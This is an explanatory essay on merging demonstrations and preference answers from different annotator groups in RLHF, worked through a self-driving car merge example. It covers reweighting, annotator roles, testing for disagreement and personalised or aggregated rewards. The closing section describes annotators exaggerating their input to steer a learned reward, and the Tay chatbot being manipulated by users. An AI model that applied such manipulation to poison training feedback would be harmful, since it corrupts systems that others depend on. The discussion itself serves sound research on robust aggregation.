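pooled share = sum over groups of (group's share of the data) × (share of the group's choices that favour x)

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) derives this formula for preference answers from several subpopulations. In the two-merge example, instructors supply a fifth of the data, so the pooled share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%, which gives the reward difference of −0.41. This figure accurately describes a population with one person like the instructors for every four like the passengers, but the company never chose that mix.

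Suppose the company decides that instructors and passengers each represent half of the target population. The share for x is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%, and the reward difference is ln(0.55/0.45) = +0.20. The car now makes merge x instead of merge y.

The estimate also depends on how many answers each person gives. If each passenger judged ten pairs of this kind and each instructor still demonstrated once, passengers would supply 98% of the data and the estimate would fall to −0.79. Likewise, an annotator who works long hours influences the learned reward more than one who works an afternoon.

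Very few people are driving instructors, so they could represent half of the target population only as proxies for a larger group, such as the human drivers who share the road with the car. That would be reasonable if instructors wanted roughly what other drivers want, but their training makes that doubtful. If they represent only themselves and the target is the general public, their weight should be close to zero and the estimate close to the passengers' −0.85.

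### Reweighting the sample

Survey researchers correct unbalanced samples by *post-stratification*. As *balance* (2023) explains, they sort respondents into cells after collecting the data, look up each cell's share of the target population, and weight the respondents so that the sample has the same proportions. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies the method to annotators. The weight of each person in a cell is

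weight = cell's share of the target population / cell's share of the annotator pool

If the target population is half instructors and half passengers, each instructor gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each passenger gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted count for x is then 80 × 2.5 + 120 × 0.625 = 275 out of 500, or 55%.

PAIR applies the weights by copying data, so that developers can use an ordinary training procedure. Here the weights have a ratio of four to one, so the company would enter each demonstration four times and each preference answer once. The copies add no information, so a learner that treated the resulting 800 entries as 800 different people would compute a 95% confidence interval that is too narrow, from 0.06 to 0.34 instead of the correct 0.02 to 0.38.

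Large corrections occur in practice. *KorNAT* (2024), a test of how well language models reflect Korean social values, surveyed Koreans online. People aged 60 and above make up 19.96% of the country's population but only 11.47% of the respondents. Weighting by age alone would count each answer from this group about 1.74 times.

Weighting to the wrong population can make a sample less representative of the people being studied. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports a survey of people who use AI assistants. Use rises steeply with education and falls with age, so weighting the sample to match all adults would have shifted it towards groups that use assistants less. The researchers instead estimated the makeup of the user population from published rates of use by age and by education, and weighted to that. A car company must likewise choose its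 target population itself, because post-stratification doesn't determine which population to represent. If the company wants to represent its riders, it should not weight to all adults, but if it wants to represent everyone on the road, the target should include people who never ride in its cars.

The method also needs enough people in every cell. If the company sorted its 400 passengers by six age bands, two genders and ten regions, it would have 120 cells with an average of about three people each. The people in each cell must also resemble the people in the same group whom the company didn't recruit. Passengers who volunteer to test a self-driving car may be bolder than other people their age, and weighting by age wouldn't correct for that.

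### When each group supplies only one kind of data

A hybrid learner faces a harder problem. The company has demonstrations only from instructors and preference answers only from passengers, and weighting the data it has can't supply the missing preference answers from instructors or demonstrations from passengers.

Two explanations fit the data equally well:

- Instructors want merge x. If they compared recordings, they would also pick x 80% of the time.
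- People take smaller gaps when they drive than they would like as passengers. If instructors compared recordings, they would pick x only 30% of the time, just as passengers do.

Suppose the company wants to know what a population split equally between the two groups would prefer when riding in the car. Under the first explanation, 55% would choose x and the reward difference would be +0.20. Under the second, 30% would choose x and the difference would be −0.85. Post-stratification returns +0.20 either way, because the weight of 2.5 raises the influence of instructors and demonstrations together. Adjusting for the instructors' age, gender or region wouldn't help, because every instructor supplied only demonstrations.

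The second explanation is a serious possibility, given the earlier evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. The company could test it cheaply by asking some of the instructors to compare recordings too.

### Three accounts of what annotators do

Post-stratification assumes that people's judgements count because of whom they represent. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this is only one of three possible reasons for listening to annotators, and that developers rarely state which one they have in mind. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a model on a reward learned from people's judgements.)

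- *Extension*: annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. If the designers think an annotator got a case wrong, they can simply overrule the answer.
- *Evidence*: annotators provide independent evidence, either about a fact, such as whether a medical dose is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence are being irrational.
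- *Authority*: the annotators' judgement gives designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature".

A single contractor has no such authority. Coyne suggests that a group of annotators could gain it if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer had agreed to let them decide.

The choice between these accounts affects how a developer should recruit and check annotators. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, the developer can reasonably test them against the designers' answers and dismiss those who differ. If annotators hold authority themselves, the same test removes the independence that their authority depends on. High agreement between annotators is reassuring when there is one correct answer, but a representative sample of a divided public should disagree.

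Coyne writes about annotators in general, but demonstrators and annotators can have different roles. The table shows how each account applies to each group separately, and to the conflict between them over merges x and y.

| Account | Instructor's demonstration | Passenger's preference answer | How to handle the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Shows the driving that the company wants | Picks the merge that the company would pick | The company decides and corrects whoever misread its wishes |
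| Evidence | Indicates which gaps are safe to enter | Indicates which merges feel comfortable | Ask which group is in a better position to know |
| Authority | Counts if instructors represent drivers | Counts if passengers represent riders | Weight by population, or use another fair procedure |

The natural reading takes its two middle columns from different rows. The company hires instructors for their skill, so they are good sources of evidence about what is safe but poor representatives of any population. Passengers may know little about safe gaps, but they have some right to decide how long they wait on a ramp. A merged reward therefore adds instructors' demonstrations, which are evidence about safety, to passengers' answers, which carry authority about waiting.

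In a pooled estimate, a group's influence grows with its share of the data. If the company collects data from ten times as many instructors, it can be more confident about which gaps are safe. But the instructors also gain more influence over how long passengers should wait, even though they have no more right to decide that than before.

For Coyne, combining authority with extension is inconsistent, but combining authority with evidence can make sense. A jury's verdict, for example, may deserve respect both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court selected the jurors at random. But jurors all answer the same question, while the instructors may be showing what is safe and the passengers reporting what is pleasant.

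Coyne recommends splitting annotation by the quality being judged and collecting each kind of judgement in the way that suits it. The car company could use instructors to establish which merges are safe enough, then let a representative sample of passengers choose among those. Separating the questions doesn't settle how much comfort should count against a small added risk. Coyne acknowledges this, but replies that a single merged reward also contains such a weighting and hides it.

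### Both groups as fallible witnesses

The best defence of pooling is that the merged reward doesn't need to represent any population. Suppose there is a fact about good driving, such as which way of merging into traffic leads to fewer collisions, and instructors and passengers both provide imperfect evidence about it. Then people's reliability matters, but not which population they come from. Evidence from more people is better, and leaving out a group because it is unrepresentative would waste good evidence.

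Condorcet's jury theorem supports this reasoning. If each person independently has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of error shrinks towards zero as the group grows. When each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. So if 80% of instructors and 60% of passengers chose merge x, the passengers would strengthen the case for x even though they are less reliable. Coyne adds that people in different situations notice different dangers, so a varied group can know more about harm than a uniform one.

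The argument fails for the conflict in the example, because most of one group chose the worse merge, whichever one that is. That group is therefore doing worse than chance, and for such a group the theorem implies that adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

The theorem also holds only if witnesses err independently. Instructors who learned from the same manual share its mistakes, and passengers who watch recordings from the same wide-angle camera may misjudge the gap in the same way. Four hundred such answers carry much less information than 400 independent ones.

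Finally, some driving trade-offs may have no correct answer. A collision rate is a fact, but it is hard to see what would make it true that a smoother ride is worth exactly three more seconds on the ramp. Coyne considers the evidence account unsuitable for questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. Pooling is therefore easiest to defend for the safety aspects of driving. For the remaining trade-offs, the company needs weights that it can justify to the people they affect.

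### InstructGPT's labellers

The best-known account of who supplied each kind of data for a language model is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The same team wrote the demonstrations and ranked the model's replies, so both kinds of data came from one population.

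The contractors' demonstrations and rankings covered different questions. Contractors wrote 89% of the training prompts for the demonstrations, while OpenAI's customers wrote 80% of those for the rankings. The demonstrations therefore mostly show how contractors would answer contractors' questions, and the rankings mostly show what contractors thought would help customers.

The researchers discuss the issue in a section titled "Who are we aligning to?" They name several groups that shaped the result:

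- The contractors produced the data. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.
- The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.
- The customers supplied prompts, and so determined much of what the model learned to do. Their own users may have wanted something else.

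The customers were not typical of all users either, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. Among the 19 contractors who answered a demographic survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and none was 65 or older. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%.

The contractors' answers reflected the researchers' instructions as well as their own tastes. The researchers told them to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person could prefer one reply when labelling and the other when evaluating. To save money, the researchers also had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, which left no record of where others would have disagreed.

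OpenAI's researchers claimed only to have shown that the method can align a model to a particular group of people for a particular use. They didn't claim that their contractors, their customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they normally rejected applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If the contractors were standing in for OpenAI, their youth and nationality are not a defect, because nobody chose them to represent the public. But describing the result as "human preferences" in general would be a mistake. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch *misattribution* and warns that it can make the developer's responsibility for a model's behaviour seem to pass to the annotators.

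Coyne reads a 2022 Anthropic paper as closer to the evidence account, because the researchers mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't select them for agreement.

### What developers have documented since 2025

Open datasets provide the most detail. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes a project that recruited more than 7,000 people from over 80 countries and, unlike InstructGPT, deliberately separated their roles. Some commented on a chatbot's replies, and separate pools of people then edited the replies to address those comments. An edited reply is a demonstration of a better answer, so this comes close to having one group judge and another demonstrate.

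Early on, many editors changed what they thought needed changing instead of following the comments. The researchers labelled these edits as bad, had people redo the tasks, and trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on 3,274 replies to rank the redone edits above the bad ones. Their rule was to side with the commenters whenever the two groups conflicted, so the reward isn't meant to represent the editors' own views. The researchers made this choice openly, whereas no one openly chooses whose views prevail when that depends on the relative size of two datasets.

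Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons for a companion dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, largely through the same two vendors. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. They needed a relevant degree to judge scientific questions and experience as software engineers to judge code. The prompts came from ordinary people's conversations with ChatGPT, so specialists often judged answers to questions that non-specialists may have asked.

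Between three and five people judged each pair of replies on a scale from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed most and discarded the whole comparison if even those three differed by more than two points. They reasoned that such a task was too subjective or that someone had overlooked something important. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes when there is a correct answer, but it would represent a population poorly because post-stratification can't restore the views of people whose answers were discarded.

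Even the choice of vendor may affect the judgments. Annotators from Scale AI tended to state strong preferences, while those from the translation company Translated, who judged the non-English prompts, more often called one reply only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the non-English prompts were easier. These explanations are hard to separate because each vendor handled different material. The same difficulty arises when instructors only demonstrate and passengers only compare.

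Some datasets have no human annotators. Wang and colleagues note that UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used collections of comparisons, relied on the language model GPT-4 as the judge. Adjusting such data for annotators' age or nationality would make no sense.

Commercial developers disclose less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored companies on 100 items of information about their models. Only seven of the 23 developers contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 14 the year before. Three of the items concern the people who produce training data: where the data came from, what instructions the workers received, how they were paid and protected, and where they were located. None covers whether the people who wrote demonstrations also compared outputs, so a company could earn full marks without disclosing whether it had merged two populations.

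Anthropic scored zero on all three items for its Claude 4 models. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company gets human-made data from internal teams and various outside vendors, and treats further details as proprietary.

Anthropic's documents from 2026 identify some of the groups involved but not their relative influence. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the training material. It also states that Anthropic may train on conversations from users who send feedback or otherwise allow it, and on data from employees who use internal versions of its models. The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 adds that crowd workers help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but its description of these workers includes no numbers,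 locations or demographics. Neither the summary nor that description identifies who wrote demonstrations, or whether the same people compared replies.

The Tom's Guide article *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked document for workers at the data company Surge AI, who wrote prompts and answers for Claude. This suggests that vendors' staff have acted as demonstrators, but it is unclear from the article how many did so or whether they also compared replies.

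Anthropic could reply that it isn't trying to represent a population. It trains Claude towards values set out in a document it calls a constitution, and Coyne regards a developer's choice of such principles as a form of extension. In that case, the annotators' demographics matter mainly because they could distort how people apply the principles. If a developer claims instead that its model reflects what users want, outsiders can check the claim only if they know how much data each group supplied and how those groups differ from the users.

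## How can disagreement be detected and kept in the model?

A company that holds both datasets can test whether instructors and passengers choose differently. The standard tool is a *likelihood-ratio test*, which measures how much better the data fit when each group has its own probability of choosing merge x. In the two-merge example, 80 of 100 instructors and 120 of 400 passengers chose x. Separate probabilities of 80% and 30% give the 500 choices a log-likelihood of −294.4, while a single probability of 40% gives −336.5. The test statistic is twice the difference:

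2 × (336.5 − 294.4) ≈ 84

Giving each group its own probability adds one adjustable number, or *degree of freedom*, to the model. If the two groups chose alike, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of samples and reach 84 in fewer than one in a billion billion.

The calculation treats the 500 choices as independent. If 40 passengers had answered ten times each, it would overstate the evidence, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

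### What a conflict between sources proves

A large statistic doesn't prove that the groups have different reward functions. If 240 of the 400 passengers had chosen x, the statistic would be 15, and the test would still reject equal choice probabilities. But one shared reward function would fit both groups' choices perfectly if the instructors' β were 3.4 times the passengers'.

A difference in β alone can't explain the actual data, because the groups' reward differences have opposite signs. The best fit with a shared reward function favours y and models the instructors as choosing at random. Separate reward functions still fit much better, with a statistic of 39.

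The reversed sign could also come from the kind of data rather than from differences between people. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018; first presented in 2017 and the study Bıyık and colleagues cite) tested the common assumption that people want a car to drive as aggressively or defensively as they do. Participants tended to prefer a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did. They preferred the style they believed was their own, but they were wrong about how they drove.

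The same driver can give a bold demonstration and a timid preference answer. It isn't obvious which is better evidence of what the driver wants. The demonstration may show a habit the driver would reject if they saw it, or the answer may reflect a flattering self-image.

In the simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), some participants preferred a car that drove like them, but most preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic. The researchers add that people may become comfortable with more aggressive styles as they come to trust the technology, so a company might have to repeat its survey.

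### Answers without a settled preference

Some answers may not express a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for annotators who had judged the same or nearly the same material more than once. One annotator scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 at different times. Another rated the harmfulness of a request about sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. When two prompts differed only in wording, the same person's ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases.

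Purely random answers, like a low β, can't reverse a group's preference. Inconsistent answers are more worrying when they lean in one direction. In one dataset, the less consistent annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The rating scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, passengers with no view on merging might favour whichever recording they see first, which would shift the learned reward in one direction.

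A forced choice can also exaggerate a disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians marked each of three chatbot replies to a prompt as acceptable or not, instead of picking one. Some questions have more than one defensible answer. A question about Malaysia's independence, for example, could refer to Malaya's independence in 1957 or the formation of Malaysia in 1963. Three people judged each prompt, and for 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority of the three people.

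That figure is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all replies. If each acceptance had been an independent event with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies. The study shows that people often accept several answers, but Chua and colleagues have to rely on the participants' written reasons to show that those answers reflect distinct viewpoints.

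The same may be true of merging. Passengers who pick y in 70% of comparisons might be content with x, and the company could find out by letting them mark both as acceptable.

### A crossed design

The company can separate these explanations with a *crossed design*, in which the same people give both demonstrations and preference answers, and the company records who gave what. The table shows how often people would choose x under the two explanations that the company can't distinguish using its existing data.

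| Explanation | Instructors demonstrate | Instructors compare | Passengers demonstrate | Passengers compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The groups have different aims | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| People choose differently as drivers and as passengers | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |

So far the company has observed only the first and last columns.

Both the change of task and the change of people may contribute to the gap of 2.23 between the instructors' demonstrations and the passengers' answers. If instructors chose x in 60% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of +0.41, the change of task would account for 0.98 of the gap and the change of people for 1.25. This split is reliable only if β is the same for every group and task.

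The company can rule out further explanations by arranging the study carefully:

- Everyone should choose from the same merges in both tasks. With three or more merges, the difference in voting rules could still reverse a ranking.
- Half of the participants should compare first and half should demonstrate first, in case one task influences the other.
- Participants should judge recordings of their own merges without knowing whose they are. If instructors reject their own driving, the demonstration probably reflects habit, limited skill or the role of driver.
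- Some comparisons should appear twice, with the recordings in the opposite order, to reveal unstable answers.

Asking each person the same question again also shows how a population divides. With one answer per person, the earlier population of 20 people who cared strongly about x and 80 who mildly preferred y looked the same as a uniform one. If each person answers twice, their two answers agree 69% of the time in the divided population and 51% in the uniform one.

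Consistency checks can miss differences in how people interpret a question, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. If one passenger takes "better" to mean faster and another takes it to mean safer, both may answer consistently. The company would have to ask them what they were judging. A crossed design also leaves out passengers who can't drive, unless a simulator is easy enough for them to use.

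### A reward function for each person

Once the company knows who gave each answer, it can estimate a reward function for every person. Most people answer too few questions for a precise estimate, so the learner also uses what it knows about others. It assumes that person i's reward is

r_i = m + η_i

where m is the group's mean and η_i is a personal deviation that usually follows a bell curve. The learner estimates the mean, the spread of the deviations and each person's reward together. Economists use a model of this kind called *mixed logit*. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, credit its introduction to a 2000 paper by Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train.

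Suppose the passengers' reward differences between x and y have a mean of −0.85 and a standard deviation of 1, and one passenger picks x in 8 of 10 comparisons. Those answers alone suggest a difference of +1.39. Combining them with the distribution across passengers lowers the estimate to about +0.5, because ten answers are weak evidence that this passenger is so unusual. If the passenger had picked x in 40 of 50 comparisons, the estimate would be about +1.1.

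The formula resembles the one Noothigattu and colleagues used for like-minded teachers, but here m is only a group's mean, not necessarily the right standard for everyone. Instructors and passengers can each have their own mean. With a crossed design, the learner can also estimate how closely a person's demonstrations match that person's answers.

The bell curve assumption can misrepresent the passengers. If half of them strongly favour x and half strongly favour y, the model puts most of them near indifference, although none of them are indifferent. The model also can't separate how strongly a person cares from how reliably they choose, so averaging the personal estimates still requires comparing strength of preference between people.

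*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the data needed per person by assuming that everyone's reward depends on the same few features. The learner discovers those features from everyone's data, then estimates only a short list of weights for each person. In the motorway example, instructors and passengers would share the features of space and delay but weigh them differently. Park and colleagues prove bounds on how much data is needed, provided that the shared features can express everyone's true reward and that people's weights vary enough to reveal every feature.

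Teacher-selection methods, such as that of Barnett and colleagues, also record who answers, but only to choose whom to ask next. They use one utility function for all teachers, so if a passenger persistently contradicts the instructors, they can treat this only as evidence that somebody is unreliable.

### Clusters and personalisation

Clustering is a compromise between learning one reward function for everybody and learning one for each person. In Park and colleagues' method, the learner fits a reward function to each cluster and assigns each person to the cluster whose reward function best explains that person's answers. With fewer clusters, each reward function is fitted to more data but matches each person's preferences less closely.

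Shashidhar and colleagues tried clustering on 21 identified workers' comparisons of text summaries. A single reward model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time. When they divided the workers into two clusters, the two models, one for each cluster, scored 53.2% and 52.7%. Guessing would score 50%, and they report no margin of error, so this is weak evidence that clustering helps.

The clusters may not match the groups the company recruited. Some instructors might cluster with the cautious passengers, which would suggest that job title is a poor guide to what people want. But if only instructors gave demonstrations and only passengers answered preference questions, the algorithm may separate the two groups because they did different tasks.

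Companies often have preference answers without names. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues designed a method called P3L for this case, which they describe in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026). It works in four steps:

1. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers.
2. For each answer, the method subtracts the rejected trajectory's numbers from the preferred one's.
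3. A statistical technique called principal component analysis finds the main directions in which these differences vary, such as more space or less delay. The method keeps each direction and its opposite.
4. A new user answers some questions, and the method gives more weight to the directions that predict those answers well.

P3L does not need to work out who gave the original answers, because it uses them only to learn how people differ. In a simulated kitchen where each user wanted one of four tasks done, P3L predicted 72% of users' answers correctly, compared with 55% for a single reward model. But a robot trained on the personalised rewards completed the user's preferred task in only 5% of attempts. When Kalra and colleagues gave the method the annotators' identities, prediction accuracy rose to 78% and task completion to 66%. Prediction accuracy alone would therefore greatly understate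 the value of recording who answered.

The method needs the number of directions in advance, and its simulated users each cared about a single objective. Personalisation works best when a system's behaviour affects only its user. For example, a car can learn how its owner likes to brake on an empty road, but how it merges also affects the driver behind.

### Keeping several reward functions

Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who argued that a learner should become less certain when its sources conflict, developed a method for doing so. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call it Multitask Inverse Reward Design. It starts from two finished reward functions, say one from instructors and one from passengers, and builds up a collection of alternatives:

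1. Draw a random proportion between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories in which roughly that proportion pursue the first reward function and the rest pursue the second.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function that explains the whole set.
4. Add it to the collection and start again.

Each reward function in the collection leads to behaviour whose average features lie between those produced by the original two. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following one of the new functions is never worse than following the worse of the original two, as measured by any weighted sum of those features. For the company, this means that neither group would do worse than if the other had decided alone. This guarantee is weak, but they show that no method of combining reward functions can give a stronger one.

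One test of the method used a simulated kitchen where one reward function favoured baking a cake and the other favoured making toast. The sensible plan was to make dough, which both recipes needed, and then wait for more information. One reward function overwhelmed the other less often under the new method than under five simpler ones, though the new method sometimes did nothing. A car could similarly match the speed of the traffic, which both merges require, before it enters a gap.

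The method assumes one true reward function that the system can learn more about later, so it doesn't resolve a conflict between two groups. If the car maximises the average reward over the collection, it again acts on a single merged reward. The balance between the groups depends on the proportions the company draws in the first step, so at least it doesn't shift when one group supplies more data.

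### MORAL

The method that comes closest to the situation of the instructors and passengers is MORAL, or Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning, by Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*. It gives demonstrations and preference answers different jobs. First it learns a separate reward function r_k from each demonstrator. It then adds these up with weights,

R = w_1 × r_1 + w_2 × r_2 + …

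and uses preference answers only to learn the weights. After each answer, the learner updates its belief about the weights by the Bradley–Terry model, trains the system on the average weights for a while, and picks another informative pair of trajectories to ask about.

In a simulated emergency, the system had to rescue six people and spend as much of the remaining time as possible fighting a fire. With 25 preference answers, MORAL rescued 5.8 people on average and fought the fire for 40 time steps. A learner that used answers alone rescued 5.6 people but fought the fire for only 12 steps, even after 1,000 answers. MORAL had an advantage because it also received 50 demonstrations of rescuing and a ready-made reward for firefighting.

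In a second test, the two simulated demonstrators had conflicting goals. One helped people and the other cleaned the floor, but both avoided breaking vases. MORAL learned policies that matched most of the trade-offs the researchers asked for. When the researchers gave answers that always favoured breaking more vases, the number of broken vases still fell during training. The weights on the demonstrators' rewards can't be negative, so the answers could only change the balance between two demonstrators who both protected vases.

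This protection also limits what annotators can ask for. Suppose one instructor would accept 0.1 seconds of delay per extra metre of space, and another would accept 0.25 seconds. Any weighted sum of their reward functions gives a trade-off between 0.1 and 0.25 seconds per metre. The passengers in the first example would accept 0.4 seconds, so they would want a merge that leaves 6 metres more space but takes 2 seconds longer. No weighting of the instructors' reward functions will make the car choose that merge.

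MORAL makes it clear who decides what, since the demonstrators define the available trade-offs and whoever answers the questions chooses among them. But Peschl and colleagues assume that a single expert gives the answers. If 400 passengers answered instead, the learner would pool their answers as if they came from one person. The experiments also used no human data, and random errors in 10% of the answers made the results considerably less accurate.

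### Comparing policies instead of rewards

Weighted sums require different people's rewards to be on a common scale. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids this requirement by using each person's ranking of a policy among all possible policies. If a policy beats 70% of the alternatives under Ann's reward function, its score for Ann is 0.7. Multiplying all of Ann's rewards by ten doesn't change that score.

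In the earlier example, the merges a, b and c are worth 1, 0 and 0.5 to instructors and 0, 1 and 0.7 to passengers. A policy assigns a probability to each merge, so the possible policies form a triangle whose corners are always taking a, b or c. A policy's score for a group is the fraction of the triangle's area occupied by policies the group likes less. Always taking c scores 0.5 for instructors and 0.7 for passengers.

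The *max-quantile* rule selects the policy with the highest minimum score. Here that policy takes c on 91% of trips and a on the other 9%, which scores 0.58 for both groups. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always scores at least 1/e, or about 0.37, for everyone, however many people there are and whatever they want. They can also efficiently find a near-optimal policy if they can measure the relevant volumes.

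In their experiments, simulated people with rewards on different scales had to share one inspector among five warehouses. Maximising total reward almost ignored one of them, while the max-quantile rule gave everyone similar results.

The rule protects minorities by ignoring how many people want each option. If 499 people want x and one wants y, it picks x or y with equal probability. The continuous version of Borda's rule adds up the scores and would choose x.

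Scores also depend on which policies count as different. If engineers list a second, identical version of merge a, policies that favour a take up more of the policy space. Always taking c then scores 0.25 for instructors instead of 0.5, even though neither their wishes nor the car's real options have changed. Alamdari and colleagues also assume that the company already knows each person's reward function accurately, apart from its zero and unit.

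### When people gain by exaggerating

A system that counts people separately gives them a reason to misrepresent what they want. Suppose one instructor and one passenger each demonstrate a merge, and the car matches the average space they leave. The instructor wants 10 metres and the passenger wants 20, so honest demonstrations produce 15. If the passenger demonstrates 30 instead, the average is exactly 20. In general, the best demonstration for a person in a group of N is

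N × (own target) − (sum of the other demonstrations)

The instructor can exaggerate too. If demonstrations can range from 5 to 35 metres, the instructor ends up showing 5 and the passenger 35. The average is again 20, so the range of possible demonstrations determines whose preference the average is closer to.

Fickinger and colleagues show that a person who knows the other demonstrations can compute such a response efficiently on longer tasks too, so we can't assume that manipulation is too difficult. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters trained it to make racist comments, partly by sending it extreme messages.

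A cleverer way of merging demonstrations can't eliminate the problem. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1978. They call a procedure *straightforward* if everyone has a demonstration that serves them best whatever the others do. If there are no limits on what people may want, every straightforward procedure must do one of the following:

- It restricts the outcome to two trajectories.
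- It lets one person choose from a fixed menu of trajectories, or of lotteries over them.
- It picks at random between procedures of these kinds.

People can't gain by misreporting their preferences in a majority vote between merges x and y, because there are only two outcomes. They also can't gain by misreporting if an instructor and a passenger each decide on half of the trips, but this method misses the compromise c. The max-quantile rule produces c, but people can manipulate it. If the passengers all pretend that c is worth only 0.51 to them instead of 0.7, the car chooses c on over 99% of trips instead of 91%. This raises their true expected utility from 0.64 to 0.70.

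Gibbard's theorem assumes that people care only about the final outcome. To include the cost of living through one's own demonstration, Fickinger and colleagues write a person's total payoff as

k × R(own demonstration) + R(the system's later behaviour)

where k is the importance of the demonstration itself. Suppose each demonstration is a single choice and the rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M. Demonstrating anything worse than the favourite costs at least k, while influencing the system gains at most M. If k is greater than M, honesty is therefore always best. Smaller values of k don't guarantee honesty but can still make lying less attractive.

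This condition is hard to meet for a self-driving car. An instructor experiences a demonstrated merge once, but the learned reward may govern thousands of later trips, so k is small. It would be larger for a car that learned from its owner's daily driving. For passengers who compare recordings, k is zero because choosing the wrong merge has no consequences for them.

Exaggeration is less tempting when the company averages over many people, because one person among 500 hardly moves the average. Organised groups are therefore a greater danger than individuals, unless the company uses a rule like max-quantile. A user also has no incentive to exaggerate when a car learns from and serves only that user, since exaggerating would give them a worse ride.

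Park and colleagues propose using payments to encourage annotators to report their preferences honestly. Each annotator reports a probability for every option, and the system combines the reports. It then charges each annotator according to how their report affects the others, much as some auctions do, so that telling the truth is everyone's best strategy. The method assumes that each annotator's satisfaction can be measured in money and added to the payment, so it has the same difficulty with unequal wealth as other uses of willingness to pay.
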